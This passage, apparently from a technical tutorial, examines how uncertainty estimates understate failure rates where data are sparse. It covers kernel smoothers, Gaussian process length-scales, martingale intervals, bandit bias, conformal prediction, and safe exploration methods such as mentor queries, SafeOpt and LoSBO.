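Certifying a failure rate below 5% therefore takes 59 trials without a failure, and certifying one below 1% takes 299. These numbers hold only if the trials are independent. If all four trials at input 2 used the same batch of parts on the same day, they may have been bound to succeed or fail together. They would then count as one trial, which rules out only failure rates above 95%.

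Many error bars use an estimate of the outcome variance, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is zero when no trial has failed. One failure in four trials gives an estimated failure rate of 25% and a noise term of 22 percentage points, but if there are no failures, both are zero. If the action fails 30% of the time in each of 100 thinly sampled regions, with four trials per region, about 24 regions will show no failures and will be ranked as the most certain by estimated uncertainty.

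The same problem affects the epistemic score of Kotelevskii and colleagues, which depends on the outcome variance divided by the density, $\sigma^2/p$. Far from the data the density falls, which should raise the score. But the estimated variance can fall even faster. Let $d_1$ be the distance from the query to the nearest example, and $d_2$ the distance to the nearest example with the opposite label. With a Gaussian kernel, the share of the weight on the opposite label is roughly $e^{-(d_2^2-d_1^2)/2h^2}$, and the estimated variance is about the same. The estimated density is proportional to $e^{-d_1^2/2h^2}$. Dividing one by the other gives

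$$\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\hat p} \;\propto\; e^{-(d_2^2 - 2d_1^2)/2h^2}$$

If $d_2$ is more than $\sqrt2$ times $d_1$, the exponent is negative and the score can be tiny even when the query is far from all data. At input 3, the nearest trial is 1 away and the nearest failure is 2.33 away. With bandwidth 0.25, the epistemic score is 1.4 points at input 0.5, 0.03 at input 2 and 0.00004 at input 3. It returns to 1.4 only at about input 5, where the nearest failure is not much farther than the nearest trial.

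The faster version of the method, which sums over a limited number of neighbours, makes this problem worse. The 20 trials nearest to inputs 2 and 3 all succeeded, so both inputs get a score of exactly zero. The method's good results on ImageNet suggest that the problem is less common with many classes and high-dimensional embeddings, where an unfamiliar image is often about equally far from examples of several classes.

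To avoid understating failure, we should not estimate the variance from a few outcomes alone. If we use the largest possible variance, 1/4, the score depends only on the density and rises as it should far from the data. We could instead add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which raises the estimate at input 2 to 1/6. The corresponding prior, in which all failure rates are equally plausible, gives a 95% upper limit of 45%. Both corrections widen the error bar to match the evidence, but only more trials or reliable prior knowledge can justify a narrow one.

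### Borrowing trials from safer inputs

A wider bandwidth can narrow an error bar without any new trials near the query. The table shows the effect at input 2 of raising the bandwidth from 0.25 to 1.

| At input 2 | Bandwidth 0.25 | Bandwidth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel count | 4 | 72 |
| Share of the weight on the four trials at 2 | 99.9% | 5.5% |
| Estimated failure rate | 0% | 0.9% |
| Noise term, with estimated variance (points) | 0 | 1.1 |
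| Noise term, with variance 1/4 (points) | 25 | 5.9 |
| Average distance to the trials used | 0.001 | 1.3 |
| Largest bias if $L = 0.1$ (points) | about 0 | 13 |

The wider kernel gives a failure rate of 0.9%, plus or minus 1.1 points. This estimate mostly describes the inputs between 0 and 1, though it looks much more trustworthy than one from four trials. If all four trials at 2 had failed, the same kernel would have given a failure rate of only 6.5%, plus or minus 2.9 points.

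Adding data in the safe region narrows the error bar further. With ten times as many trials between 0 and 1 and the same failure rate there, the noise term at 2 would shrink from 1.1 to 0.4 points.

Choosing the bandwidth by cross-validation, as Kotelevskii and colleagues do, gives little protection against understating failure. On the 204 trials, the smoother predicts success everywhere with either bandwidth, so both are correct on 202. Even if the choice did affect predictions at input 2, accuracy would change little, because only 2% of the trials are there. Holding out the whole cluster at 2 would be a more relevant test, but four trials provide little evidence. An action that fails 10% of the time would succeed in all four with probability 66%.

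Borrowing is justified if the failure rate changes slowly enough. With $L = 0.1$ and variance 1/4, the noise and bias at bandwidth 1 add up to 19 points, less than the 25 points of noise from the four local trials. With $L = 1$, the possible bias exceeds 100 points and the borrowed trials are useless. It is a mistake to count the borrowed trials in the noise term but leave out the bias term. The adaptive rule of Zhao and colleagues compares the two terms to choose the number of neighbours. At input 2 it would use 164 trials if $L = 0.1$ and only 5 if $L = 1$.

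### Length-scales that are too long

In a Gaussian process, a length-scale that is too long has the same effect as a bandwidth that is too wide. At input 3, the standard deviation was 50 points with a length-scale of 0.25 and 41 points with a length-scale of 1. A length-scale of 5 would reduce it to 24 points or less, although nobody has tried the action within one unit of that input.

People usually choose the length-scale that maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed outcomes. With a prior mean of zero, its logarithm is

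$$-\frac12\log\det(K+s^2I) \;-\; \frac12\,\mathbf y^\top(K+s^2I)^{-1}\mathbf y \;-\; \frac n2\log 2\pi$$

The determinant term penalises kernels that allow many different functions, and the next term penalises a poor fit. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, explain why choosing the length-scale that maximises the likelihood can produce overly narrow error bars. When data are few, both short and long length-scales can fit them, so the likelihood falls only slowly on either side of its maximum. The true length-scale may then be much shorter than the chosen one. The 204 trials had nearly the same outcome everywhere, so a long length-scale fits them well, whatever happens beyond input 2.

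Fiedler and colleagues studied the two directions of error separately. They argue that their error bound remains valid if the assumed length-scale is too short, because a shorter length-scale allows every function that a longer one allows. However, the norm limit $B$ may have to rise, since the same function can have a larger norm under the shorter length-scale. If the true length-scale is 0.5 and the assumed one is 0.2, the norm can be larger by a factor of up to about 1.6.

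If the assumed length-scale is too long, the true function may lie outside the set of functions that the model allows. Fiedler and colleagues tested this with 50 functions whose length-scale was 0.2, using a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 0.5. For each function, they generated 10,000 datasets of 50 noisy observations and checked whether the error bars contained the whole function. The error bars were supposed to fail in at most 10% of the datasets, but for 2 of the 50 functions they failed more often. When the permitted failure rate was set to 0.01%, they exceeded it for 13 functions. The researchers found no such violations when they generated the test functions in a different way, so the problem can be easy to miss in a simulation.

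They also derive a bound for kernels that are slightly wrong. It requires a limit on the difference between the assumed and true kernels, and it treats the difference partly as additional noise that grows with the number of observations. In the same experiment, the bound contained every function, but its average width was about 95. The example function they plot has norm 2, so its values must lie between −2 and 2, which makes a bound that wide useless.

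Capone and colleagues instead estimate which length-scales are plausible. They update a prior over length-scales with the data and find an interval that contains 95% of the resulting probability. The shortest length-scale in this interval determines the error bar. In theory, the error bar also needs a very large multiplier, which they replace with a constant in their experiments. The table shows how often the true outcomes fell outside the error bars in some of these tests. The standard method uses only the most likely length-scale, and the averaging method averages over many plausible ones.

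| Dataset and number of training examples | Shortest plausible length-scale | Standard method | Averaging method |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| House prices, 450 | 35% | 48% | 44% |
| Wine quality, 200 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Robot arm, 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |
| Robot arm, 10,000 | 1% | 97% | not tested |

The correction helped in every case, and the robot-arm results show that a large dataset does not make the standard error bars reliable. But 35% of the house prices still fell outside the corrected bars, a larger share than with 50 training examples. The test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the results are little evidence about inputs such as 3. For such inputs, the correction depends on the prior over length-scales and on having chosen the right family of kernels.

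### Intervals that remain valid under a wrong prior

A different approach avoids trusting the prior at all. Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, compare each candidate function $f$ with all the functions that the prior considers possible. After $t$ observations, they compute

$$R_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{g\sim\text{prior}}\left[\frac{\mathcal L_t(g)}{\mathcal L_t(f)}\right]$$

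where $\mathcal L_t(f)$ is the probability density of the observed outcomes if $f$ is the true function. For the true function, this ratio starts at 1 and its expected next value always equals its current value. A process with this property is called a martingale. Because the ratio is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. If we keep all functions with a ratio below 20, the true one therefore stays in the set at all times with probability at least 95%, even if the prior is wrong.

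We can apply the same argument to the failure rate at input 2. After four successes, $\mathcal L(p) = (1-p)^4$. If the prior makes all failure rates equally plausible, the average of $\mathcal L$ over the prior is 1/5, so we keep the rates for which

$$\frac{1/5}{(1-p)^4} < 20$$

This gives an upper limit of 68%. The earlier limit of 53% is tighter, but it is valid only if we fixed the number of trials beforehand. The new limit holds even if we check the results after every trial and stop whenever we like.

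Suppose the prior puts all its probability on a failure rate of 1%. The usual posterior would do the same whatever the data, but the upper limit of the martingale interval is still 53%. If the prior instead puts all its probability on 50%, which fits the four successes poorly, the limit rises to 76%. A bad prior therefore makes the interval wider, but the interval remains valid.

In one of Neiswanger and Ramdas's simulations, the true function came from a Gaussian process with length-scale 1, but the model assumed a length-scale of 3. The usual error bars were already too narrow after three observations and stayed too narrow as more data arrived. Their martingale-based intervals were very wide at first and then narrowed around the true function. When the prior was correct, these intervals were wider than the usual error bars.

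The method still needs a correct model of the noise and a restriction on the set of possible functions. In their simulations, Neiswanger and Ramdas imposed this restriction by trusting the prior slightly, which weakens the protection. Coverage began to fail when the noise was larger than the model assumed, though a more cautious version of the ratio gave promising results.

### A model that is wrong by a limited amount

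Bandit algorithms need valid upper bounds, so a misspecified kernel can mislead their exploration as well. Bogunovic and Krause assume that some function allowed by the model is within $\varepsilon$ of the true function at every input. After $t$ observations with noise level $s$, they increase the multiplier of the posterior standard deviation by

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt t}{s}$$

The increase grows with $t$ because the model's error is systematic and does not average out. If we make $n$ observations at the query, the standard deviation is about $s/\sqrt n$. Multiplying it by $\varepsilon\sqrt n/s$ gives $\varepsilon$, so the error bar never shrinks below the model's possible error.

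A small error in the model can matter greatly where the data are sparse. For the 204 trials, with $s = 1/2$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to 5 percentage points, the multiplier increases by 1.4. With length-scale 0.25, that increase widens the error bar by 10 points at input 0.5, 32 at input 2 and 71 at input 3.

If $\varepsilon$ is unknown, Bogunovic and Krause use another algorithm, which samples the most uncertain inputs in successively longer phases and eliminates inputs that seem clearly inferior. Its error bars may be invalid and it may eliminate the best input, but they prove that a nearly optimal one always remains, which protects the total reward. In general, no algorithm can avoid regret of order $\varepsilon T$ over $T$ rounds. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a million rounds, that is about 50,000 units, ignoring constants.

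The condition on $\varepsilon$ has to hold at every input. If the action fails 90% of the time in one small region where the model allows a failure rate of at most 10%, then $\varepsilon$ is at least 80 percentage points, and the corrected error bars are too wide to be useful at any input.

### Narrow failure regions and missing variables

A failure region can be narrow enough to fall between trials even where the data seem dense. The trials nearest to input 0.5 are at 0.4975 and 0.5025. Suppose the action always fails between 0.498 and 0.502 and rarely fails on either side. With bandwidth 0.1, the kernel count at 0.5 is about 50 and every error bar there is narrow, although no trial falls inside the failure region. The Lipschitz constant would have to be about 2,000 to allow for such a region, because the failure rate climbs from near 0 to 1 within 0.0005 of the nearest trial. A constant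 that large would make the bias term useless almost everywhere.

If the inputs are random instead of evenly spaced, the probability that 200 trials all miss a region covering 1% of the range is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. The same formula applies to a record with no failures, so a 95% chance of hitting the region at least once again requires 299 trials.

Even when a trial hits such a region, smoothing can hide it. The two failures near 1/3 and 2/3 could be chance failures of an action that fails 1% of the time everywhere, or each could mark a narrow region where the action always fails. In both cases, the smoother averages them with the surrounding successes. Repeating the trials at exactly those two inputs would soon distinguish the explanations, because the next few trials would probably succeed if the failure rate is 1%.

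A missing variable causes a similar problem because the model treats different conditions as identical. Suppose the action always fails in freezing weather and never otherwise, and one day in 20 is freezing. If all the trials take place in summer, 299 clean trials at input 2 appear to show that the failure rate is below 1%. But the failure rate is 5% over the whole year and 100% on freezing days. More summer trials would only narrow the error bar. Feature collapse in a neural network has the same effect, except that the network discards a difference that was present in its input.

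Adding temperature to the distance solves the problem if we know that temperature matters. If the summer trials took place at 20 °C and the bandwidth for temperature is 5 °C, the kernel count at input 2 on a day at −5 °C falls from 299 to about 0.001. But we still have to choose or estimate the bandwidth or length-scale for temperature. The kernels that Capone and colleagues study have a separate length-scale for each input variable, and a variable with a very long length-scale has almost no effect on the model. If temperature hardly varied during the trials, we cannot tell from the outcomes which length-scale is right.

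When the relevant variable is unknown, it helps to run the trials under a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the action. Among 299 randomly chosen days, about 15 would be freezing, and the chance of recording no failure would be about one in five million.

### When earlier outcomes decide where the data come from

A bandit algorithm uses earlier outcomes to choose which inputs or actions to sample, and this biases the averages. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie et al., 2017) proves that each action's average reward is too low in expectation under two conditions. First, an action with a higher average must be at least as likely to be sampled again, other things being equal. Second, when the algorithm does not choose an action, that action's outcomes must not affect which other one it chooses. Common algorithms, including versions of UCB, meet both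 conditions.

The bias arises because the algorithm samples an action less after bad luck, so its effect stays in the action's average, as we saw with GP-UCB. After good luck, the algorithm samples the action more, and the new outcomes pull the average back towards the truth.

In a small example by Nie and colleagues, we try two actions once each and then repeat the one that did better, choosing action 1 if they tie. With true success rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the expected errors in the observed success rates are

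$$-\tfrac12\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\tfrac12\,\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1)$$

If both actions succeed half the time, each observed success rate is 43.75% on average, which is 6.25 points too low.

The estimate for the action that looks best has the opposite bias, known as the winner's curse. If we choose the action with the higher observed success rate after the third trial, that rate is 68.75% on average, so the action seems to fail about 31% of the time when it really fails 50% of the time. The theorem still holds because it concerns the average for a given action, whether or not that action ends up looking best.

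For an agent that seeks success, the downward bias exaggerates the failure rate of abandoned actions, so the agent may miss a good action but does not mistake a dangerous one for a safe one. The bias is more worrying when a tester searches for failures, because the theorem then applies with failures in place of rewards. A tester who returns to regions where failures have occurred will leave other regions after a few lucky successes, and the observed failure rates in those regions will be too low on average. In the three-trial example, two regions that each fail 30% of the time have average observed failure rates of 27% and 23%.

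The winner's curse also occurs when people fix all the trials in advance and then pick the cleanest record. Suppose 20 actions each fail 30% of the time, and we try each one four times. About five will show no failures, and there is a 99.6% chance that at least one will show none. If we select an action because its record is clean, the 53% upper limit on its failure rate no longer has 95% confidence. To cover all 20 actions at once, we can allow each limit an error probability of $0.05/20$, which raises the limit after four clean trials to 78%. Certifying a failure rate below 5% then takes 117 clean trials instead of 59.

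Fresh trials solve both problems. We can use one set of outcomes to choose the action and a separate set to estimate its failure rate. Nie and colleagues compare this with a correction that adjusts the averages according to how likely the algorithm was to make the choices it did. The correction reduced both the bias and the estimation error in their experiments, but it requires knowing how the algorithm chose, whereas separate trials require only funding.

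How long the bias lasts also depends on the algorithm. In simulations with three actions and 500 rounds, the bias in the best action's average soon disappeared with a UCB algorithm because it kept choosing that action. The bias persisted with a greedy algorithm, which always chooses the action with the highest average. With both algorithms, the averages for the inferior actions could remain too low.

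### Guarantees that hold only on average

A regret guarantee limits the total loss over all rounds, so it can hold even if the agent fails every time in a rare region. With two actions, one context and a million rounds, the earlier regret bound was about 2,000 units. Suppose a problem with many contexts has the same bound. If one context in 1,000 falls in a region where the agent always chooses an action that fails, and each failure loses one unit, the region adds only 1,000 units to the regret.

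The guarantee of Zhao and colleagues allows for poor choices where contexts are rare, and assumes a fixed limit on how much worse any action can be than the best one. They point out that without this limit, the losses could grow as contexts become rarer. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases where mistakes do the most harm in the rarest contexts.

Prediction intervals also often understate failure in rarely sampled regions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for the expected fall in blood pressure. Even if 95% of the ranges are correct, they could be wrong for every patient under 25. For example, if these patients are 4% of the total and 99% of the other ranges are correct, the overall coverage is just over 95%.

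Split conformal prediction is a popular way to obtain such an average guarantee with any model. We fit the model on part of the data and calculate its absolute errors on the $m$ remaining examples. For 95% coverage, we take the error with rank $0.95(m+1)$, rounded up, counting from the smallest. The interval for a new prediction extends by this amount on either side of it. The guarantee requires the new example to come from the same distribution as the data, which can have any shape.

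Suppose we fit a model on half of the 204 trials and it predicts a failure rate of 1% everywhere. The other 102 trials include one failure. The error is 0.01 for each success and 0.99 for the failure, so the 98th smallest error is 0.01. The interval for the next outcome therefore runs from 0 to 0.02 at every input, which means predicting success everywhere. If one use in 1,000 is at input 3 and the action fails 90% of the time there, the interval is wrong in 90% of those cases, but this adds only 0.09 percentage points to the overall error rate. There is an 82% chance that a dataset of 204 trials would contain no example from such a rare region.

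We would prefer conditional coverage, in which the interval contains the true value 95% of the time at each input. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier impossibility result, which shows that any method guaranteeing this for every possible distribution must produce intervals with infinite expected length at almost every input. The only exceptions are inputs with positive probability on their own, such as 2 if testers return to exactly that value.

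Suppose a method gives a short interval at some input $x$, and we change the outcomes in a region around $x$ that contains only one input in a million. A dataset of 204 trials will miss this region 99.98% of the time, so the data and the interval will almost always stay the same. Since we could have changed the outcomes to any value, the interval would have to include every value to cover all the possibilities. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the average outcome at an input, which is the failure rate when outcomes are 0 or 1.

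Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. High enough overall coverage always satisfies it. If $\delta$ is 10%, an overall coverage of 99.5% is enough, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. This makes the intervals much wider, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better for all groups at once. For groups as small as one in 1,000, the overall coverage would have to be 99.995%, and split conformal prediction would need 19,999 examples outside the training set before its intervals became finite.

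The requirement is easier to meet if we choose a limited collection of groups, such as patients similar to the one in question. Barber and colleagues modify split conformal prediction to do this, and show that the intervals widen more when the collection is more complex. But a 95% interval still needs at least 19 examples from each group outside the training set. With the four trials at input 2, even an interval set by the largest error guarantees only 80% coverage.

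If the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the input, methods with a shrinking bandwidth can approach conditional coverage as data accumulate. This works only where new data keep arriving near the query, so more trials at input 2 would eventually give a useful interval there but not at input 3.

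## What should an agent do where data are rare and a mistake cannot be undone?

An agent sometimes has to act at a rarely sampled input where a mistake could do permanent damage. An optimistic agent adds the error bar to its estimate of an action's value and so tends to try uncertain actions, while a pessimistic agent subtracts it and tends to avoid them. The agent can also ask for help when the error bar is too wide.

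### Three decisions at input 2

In the earlier bandit example, the agent chose between action A, which had succeeded in all four trials at input 2, and action B, which had succeeded in 360 of 400. The error bars were 50 percentage points for A and 5 for B. Suppose the agent asks for help when an error bar exceeds 20 points.

| Rule | Action A | Action B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism: estimate plus error bar | 150% | 95% | Take A |
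| Pessimism: estimate minus error bar | 50% | 85% | Take B |
| Asking: error bar alone | 50 points | 5 points | Ask about A |

If A succeeds only half the time, the optimistic agent takes it about nine more times, as we saw. This does little harm if each failure loses one unit of reward. But if failures are irreparable, the agent has a 99.8% chance of causing at least one over nine trials.

The pessimistic agent avoids A, but if A never fails, the agent gives up 10 points of success in every round. A's lower bound would overtake B's after 41 more trials without a failure, but the agent never takes A, so the error bar stays at 50 points. The agent therefore collects no data in the rare region and never learns that it was too cautious.

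Pessimism also only ranks the available actions, all of which may be too risky. B fails one time in ten, so the probability of at least one failure in nine rounds is 61%. If a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, an action breaks even only at a success rate of 99%, and the agent should take neither A nor B. It needs a safe fallback, such as doing nothing, and should act only when the lower bound reaches a set minimum.

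Asking takes up a supervisor's time. If the supervisor lets the agent take A and stands ready to step in, the error bar falls to 20 points after 21 more trials, and the agent can then act alone. Asking only helps if the supervisor can prevent the damage or knows more about A than the four trials show.

### Why optimism assumes recoverable errors

The regret argument for optimism holds only if the loss in any one round is limited and there are later rounds in which to use the data from each mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. Theories of reinforcement learning, for example, typically assume that the agent can undo the effects of any action or that it starts afresh in each episode.

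A low average loss, such as the 0.002 per round in the earlier regret bound, does not protect against catastrophe. If we interpret it as a 0.2% chance of catastrophe in each round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls below half after 347 rounds and is practically zero after a million.

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut, 2026), a research agenda, illustrates the problem with an example called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, the other leads to 0, and the agent has tried neither. The estimates and error bars are the same for both actions, so no rule based on them can do better than guessing. A single trial would reveal which action is which, but by then the agent could not change the outcome. The agent therefore needs information from a source other than its own trials.

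### Asking a mentor when the nearest known case is too far away

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent sees an input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$ if action $y$ is taken on input $x$. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all $T$ rounds, and the regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

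The agent has to carry the mentor's answers over to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Here $\pi^m(x)$ is the action the mentor would take at $x$. The inequality limits the loss from using the mentor's answer for $x'$ at a different input $x$. With $L = 0.1$, the loss from using the answer for input 2 would be at most half a percentage point at input 2.05 and at most 10 points at input 3.

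This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as $T$ grows, which means near-certain catastrophe even with a perfect mentor. Their proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many short sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. A wrong action adds very little risk, because the sections are short and both actions are equally good at the boundaries, but these risks accumulate over many rounds. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, $L = 1$ and 1,000 questions, an agent that guesses in the remaining sections has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

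To rule out such cases, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy (rule for choosing actions) belongs to a known class that cannot fit every possible pattern of answers. Their algorithm then works as follows:

1. It gives a weight to each of many candidate policies and picks one at random in proportion to the weights.
2. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
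3. In the other rounds, it finds the nearest recorded input at which the mentor took the action that the chosen policy proposes. If that input is farther away than $\varepsilon^{1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions, the agent asks. Otherwise, it takes the action.

The weights limit the number of wrong actions to about $T\varepsilon$, and the distance check limits the added chance of catastrophe from each to $L\varepsilon^{1/n}$. The regret is therefore at most about $LT\varepsilon^{1+1/n}$. Choosing $\varepsilon = T^{-2n/(2n+1)}$ makes this bound proportional to $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, so the total added chance of catastrophe goes to zero as $T$ grows. The number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, so the share of rounds with a question also goes to zero. The algorithm does not require the value of $L$. The table shows these rates for a million rounds, ignoring constants (including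 $L$) and logarithms.

| Input dimensions | Distance beyond which the agent asks | Added chance of catastrophe | Rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.004 | 6% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 52% | 72% |

In ten dimensions, the agent asks the mentor for help in most rounds and still gets little protection, for the same reason that local averages need so many samples there. The guarantee also covers only how the agent does relative to the mentor, so it offers little safety if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe.

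Plaut reports a later extension to problems where actions permanently change the agent's situation. It guarantees that the average reward lost per round, compared with the mentor, goes to zero. He acknowledges that both results unrealistically require the agent to measure similarity perfectly.

A test in the video game CoinRun shows how hard it can be to recognise when to ask for help. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. They then tested several methods for deciding when to hand control to a mentor. Standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs, including an ensemble, did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Asking with a fixed probability at every step worked better, because an agent that has spent a long time on a level has probably missed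 the coin. Plaut notes that this succeeds only because running to the wall does no harm in the game. He suspects that the detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those they were designed for.

### When nobody is available to ask

Without a mentor, the agent can abstain by following a safe fallback policy. Plaut describes an algorithm for this case that he and Sarah Liaw published in 2026. Abstaining earns 0, and the agent doesn't learn what acting would have earned. Acting earns a positive reward at one thoroughly familiar input, and the reward is Lipschitz with constant $L$, so at distance $d$ it can be at most $Ld$ lower. The algorithm divides the inputs into small regions and acts in each region near the familiar input until the data show that the region's reward is negative. Farther away it always abstains. It explores farther from the familiar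 input if the agent expects more rounds, because the agent has more time to benefit from what it learns.

The average regret per round goes to zero if the inputs come independently from the same distribution. The agent may still suffer losses, but the Lipschitz constant limits their size. The method is therefore better suited to problems where mistakes are harmful than to those where even one mistake is unacceptable.

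### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the maximum of an unknown function in as few trials as possible, usually using a Gaussian process. Safe Bayesian optimisation also requires the function to be at least some threshold $h$ at every input tried. For example, an engineer may want to tune a robot's controller without trying any setting that makes the robot crash.

SafeOpt, a popular algorithm from 2015, starts with a few inputs that people already know to be safe. It calculates the lower bound $\ell(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$ from the Gaussian process and adds an input $x'$ to the safe set if some safe input $x$ satisfies

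$$\ell(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$$

SafeOpt is pessimistic in judging which inputs are safe. Among the safe inputs that could be the maximum or could help to enlarge the safe set, it tries the one with the widest error bar. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the algorithm to several safety limits at once for tuning robots.

Suppose action A must succeed at least 80% of the time. With $\beta = 2$ and a length-scale of 0.25, the lower bound is about 84% at input 0.5 and 45% at input 2, so the agent may try A at 0.5 but not yet at 2. If the Lipschitz constant $L$ is 0.1, a lower bound of 90% at input 1 is enough to certify input 2. With an estimate of 99% at input 1, the standard deviation there must be at most 4.5 points, which takes the equivalent of about 120 direct observations. An agent using SafeOpt can therefore eventually sample the rare region, while one using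 plain pessimism never does. If $L = 1$, even a success rate of exactly 99% at input 1 certifies only inputs up to 1.19, so the agent has to advance in short steps and collect many trials at each.

### Safety with a rule-of-thumb constant

SafeOpt is safe only if its lower bounds hold, but programmers often replace the valid multiplier with a fixed $\beta$ of 2, 3 or 4. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested $\beta = 2$ on 100 random functions, using 10,000 datasets for each function and 100 noisy observations per dataset. On average, the function went outside the error bars at one or more inputs in 27% of the datasets, though this share varied greatly between functions. They took all the observations at inputs between 0 and 1 but checked the error bars from −2 to 2, so much of the test concerned inputs far from the data.

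They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function and counted the runs that tried at least one unsafe input. For the valid error bars, they allowed a failure probability of 1%.

| Error bars | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid multiplier with the function's true norm | 0 |
| Same formula with the norm set to a quarter of its true value | 1,338 |

These percentages apply to one artificial function, but they show that a common rule of thumb can fail badly even when the kernel and its length-scale are correct. Adjusting $\beta$ after a few failures does not help if even one failure is unacceptable.

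The last row is also a problem for the valid formula, which requires an upper limit on the function's norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers currently have no way to derive such a limit from what they usually know about a machine. Choosing a very large limit to be safe can make the error bars so wide that the algorithm never leaves its starting region.

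Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose LoSBO, which does not use the Gaussian process for safety at all. If the noise never exceeds $E$, an outcome $y$ at input $x$ shows that the function is at least $y - E$ there, so LoSBO adds $x'$ to the safe set if

$$y - E - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$$

If $L$ and $E$ are correct, every trial is certain to be safe, rather than safe with high probability. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe input to try next, so a poor choice of $\beta$ can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. LoSBO also searched well in Fiedler and colleagues' experiments, although they have no proof that it always explores enough. They argue that engineers can often derive a Lipschitz constant from physics or accurate simulations. Estimating it by experiment would require trials that have to be safe before the constant is known.

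LoSBO suits measurements with small errors, but not single successes and failures. An action with a 1% success rate can succeed once, so $E$ has to be almost 1, and one success at input 2 certifies nothing. We could average many trials at each input, but the noise in an average stays within a useful limit only with high probability, and the agent would have to risk those trials first.

Another approach estimates the norm from the data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm. As with estimates of the Lipschitz constant, any such guarantee needs an assumption about how the sampled and unsampled regions are related.

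### Widening a bound on the loss where neighbours are far away

The methods above bound an unknown function, but someone who relies on an existing model may only want to know how wrong its next prediction could be. *Locus* (Barreto, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) estimates an upper bound on the prediction's loss and uses the distance to the neighbours to raise that bound where data are scarce. A person can then review the predictions whose bound exceeds a tolerance $\tau$.

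Locus fits a model of the loss $Z$ to one set of held-out examples. The model produces many plausible versions of $F(z \mid x)$, the probability that the loss at $x$ is at most $z$. Where data are scarce, Locus uses one of the more pessimistic versions. At each $z$ it takes the $\gamma$-quantile of the versions, and a smaller $\gamma$ gives more probability to large losses. It calculates $\gamma$ from the distance $r$ to the 50th nearest neighbour:

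$$\gamma = 0.9 - \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad s = \frac{r - r_{50\%}}{r_{90\%} - r_{50\%}}$$

where $r_{50\%}$ and $r_{90\%}$ are the median and the 90th percentile of this distance among the examples. At a typical input $\gamma$ is about 0.53, and far from the data it falls to 0.15.

We then use a second held-out set to choose which quantile of the resulting distribution serves as the bound $U(x)$, so that a new loss exceeds it with probability at most $\alpha$. If we accept a prediction only when $U(x) \le \tau$, any accepted prediction with a loss above $\tau$ also has a loss above $U(x)$, so at most a fraction $\alpha$ of all cases are accepted with a loss above $\tau$. Like the guarantee of split conformal prediction, this guarantee holds only on average, so failures can still be frequent in a rare region.

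The widening also has a maximum. If we calculate the distances from the 204 trials, $\gamma$ is already about 0.15 at input 2, because most of the 50 nearest trials are more than a unit away, and it is the same at inputs 3 and 10. Choosing a pessimistic version of the loss model changes nothing if every version predicts small losses there.

Barreto and colleagues tested Locus on 13 regression datasets with a random forest as the predictor. They set $\tau$ so that about 30% of all losses exceeded it, and had each method accept about 70% of the predictions. For some of the datasets, the table gives the percentage of accepted predictions with a loss above $\tau$. The isolation forest scores how unusual an input is, and the variance method estimates how much the outcome varies.

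| Dataset | Isolation forest | Outcome variance | Locus, no widening | Locus, with widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 34.8 | 26.6 | 18.8 | 19.3 |
| Medical spending | 36.4 | 24.8 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Airfoil noise | 31.0 | 27.5 | 24.7 | 23.1 |
| Concrete strength | 33.5 | 27.7 | 25.3 | 26.2 |
| Student achievement | 29.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 28.8 |

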